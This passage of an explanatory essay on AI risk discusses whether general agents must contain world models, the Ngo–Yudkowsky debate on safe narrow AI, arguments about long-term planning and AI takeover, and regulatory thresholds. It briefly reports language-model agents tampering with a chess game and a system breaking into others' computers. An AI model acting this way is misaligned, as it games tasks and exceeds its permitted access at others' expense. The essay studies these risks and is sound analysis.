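The result does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error, and a separate proof shows that no other method would do better. Suppose one button is always more likely than another to open a door. An agent whose only goal is to open the door on its next step will press the better button whether it works 30% or 90% of the time, so its choice is perfect but doesn't reveal how often the button works.

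*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to answer every either-or question does at least half as well as a perfect agent, yet its answers carry no information. The guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 50%, a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the maximum error rises from 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points.

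The result for partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random for as long as necessary, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. The result could fail if the agent also had to achieve the goals quickly, and it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can see.

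### What the theorem means for strategic awareness

The theorem makes narrow systems' lack of generality and their lack of a broad world model look less like rival explanations. An agent that could complete many long projects involving companies, computers and people would probably need an accurate model of how they respond to its actions. That model would include much of what strategic awareness requires. The theorem does not apply to a Go program, which pursues a single goal, or to AlphaFold, which does not act in the environment it describes.

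Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a general agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Strategic awareness requires such planning, so their result doesn't show that every general agent is strategically aware.

Another reason is that attempts to shut an agent down or seize control of its computers may be very rare in its training environment. The theorem allows a competent agent to be badly wrong about rare events.

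The assumption that every state can lead to every other is an even bigger obstacle. Permanent deletion of an agent and a permanent takeover both violate it, because neither can be undone. The theorem therefore excludes the events that matter most to strategic awareness. General agents may still understand these events, since language models can learn about them from training data, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

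### Chess and cancer

AI systems became superhuman at chess without becoming dangerous. Since 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have disagreed about how far this pattern extends. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observes that AI has met several grand challenges with much less generality than people expected. He hopes AI could do important scientific work the same way. As Ngo understands him, Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and agency are too closely linked for this to work on the hardest problems.

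The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tries to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasoning. Of all the plans that would cure cancer, many involve gathering resources, because money, laboratories and computers help with almost any difficult project. Plans that also respect everything people care about are much rarer, since human values take far more information to describe than a simple rule to do whatever works. A system that searches for a plan likely to succeed will therefore tend to find one that gains power in ways people would object to. The danger is in the plan itself, so it exists even if the system only writes the plan down.

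Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, because people have built safe programs that do it. He thought it very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer fall somewhere in between, and since the argument has the same form for every task, it does not show where the danger begins.

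One answer in the discussion was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and building a company are both hard, but only the company involves many people. Ngo accepted that these factors matter but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level. Another commenter suggested that a specialised program might safely make a billion dollars from the stock market, but that a company selling a real product against strong competitors would need a system that could outwit people. Such a system might soon realise that it could outwit its owners.

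Comparing the options each system searches through resolves much of the disagreement. Stockfish searches only legal moves. The language-model agents that tampered with a chess game could consider much more, just as a person determined to beat a grandmaster might secretly use Stockfish or distract the opponent. Chess programs were safe because of how people built them, not because of the game itself.

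AlphaFold solved a major scientific problem without any model of people, but a system that ran a whole cancer research programme would have to consider patients, regulators and funders, so Yudkowsky's argument would apply to it much more strongly. Ngo is right that a difficult goal does not by itself require such a system. Drexler and Branwen disagree on a separate question, whether people will keep the work divided into safe parts.

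Ngo also argues that evolution selected humans for agency more than for mathematics, so an AI system might be far better than people at science while remaining worse at gaining power. He admits that this offers only temporary protection, because a sufficiently capable system could take over even if gaining power were its weakest skill.

### Would long-term planning give AI a decisive advantage?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many technical tasks, including hacking, but doubt that it will gain much from making long-term plans.

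They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game, a bridge design or a choice of shares for the coming week. Trading programs and driverless cars count as short-term AI, even though they act without waiting for approval. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal. They argue that AI could escape human control only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than people assisted by short-term AI. The relevant comparison is between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

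They offer several reasons to think the human-led company could compete:

- Predictions get worse as they reach further ahead. Powerful computers greatly improve a weather forecast for the next few days but add little to one for a distant date, and the same may be true of business and politics.
- Swedish army test results suggest that leaders are not exceptionally good at processing information. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much.
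- Reinforcement learning becomes harder over long periods. If each step has a 1% chance of ending in failure, a system will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.
- A system trained on short tasks has no obvious reason to develop a long-term goal unless that goal helps with the tasks.

The Swedish data are weak evidence about what an AI system far outside the normal human range could do. They compare people within that range, and companies choose leaders partly for qualities that the tests did not measure.

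The point about prediction is stronger, but it may support the opposite conclusion. When nobody can predict the future, it makes sense to collect resources that will be useful whatever happens. Carlsmith defines power as such resources, and seeking them does not require an elaborate strategy. An agent could try to gain more computing power now and decide later what to do with it.

Events have also weakened the argument about training. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train general agents that can work for many hours. The Hugging Face attack fits the claim that systems pursue the short-term objectives they were trained on, but it also shows that a short-term objective can lead a system to break into other people's computers.

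The comparison between AI and people with AI tools remains important because every narrow system that strengthens people's defences raises the skill an attacker needs. This helps only if the defenders have the better tools and use them in time.

### How rules draw the line

Lawmakers have had to choose a dividing line before researchers settle these questions. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A network that outputs only chess or Go moves does not meet the second requirement, however much computing power its developers used.

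This rule is a sensible way to exclude systems that are unlikely to escape human control, but it is a poor guide to misuse. It would probably also exclude a tool that outputs only protein sequences, even if that tool could help someone make a weapon.

AI companies tend to set thresholds by domain. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, rate hacking separately from help with biological and chemical weapons. Such thresholds are closer to Carlsmith's first condition because they depend on how well a model can do a particular dangerous task, so a system could cross one without being good at anything else. But each company applies its thresholds to its own leading models, which are nearly all general.

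Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm caused by systems that combine his three properties (high autonomy, generality and intelligence), with exemptions for more limited systems. He would also cap the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. According to Keep The Future Human, many of the most capable narrow systems use far less than the caps would allow.

Any such classification can go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's scores even when the underlying model stays the same. A regulator that assessed a model only before its release would miss the change.
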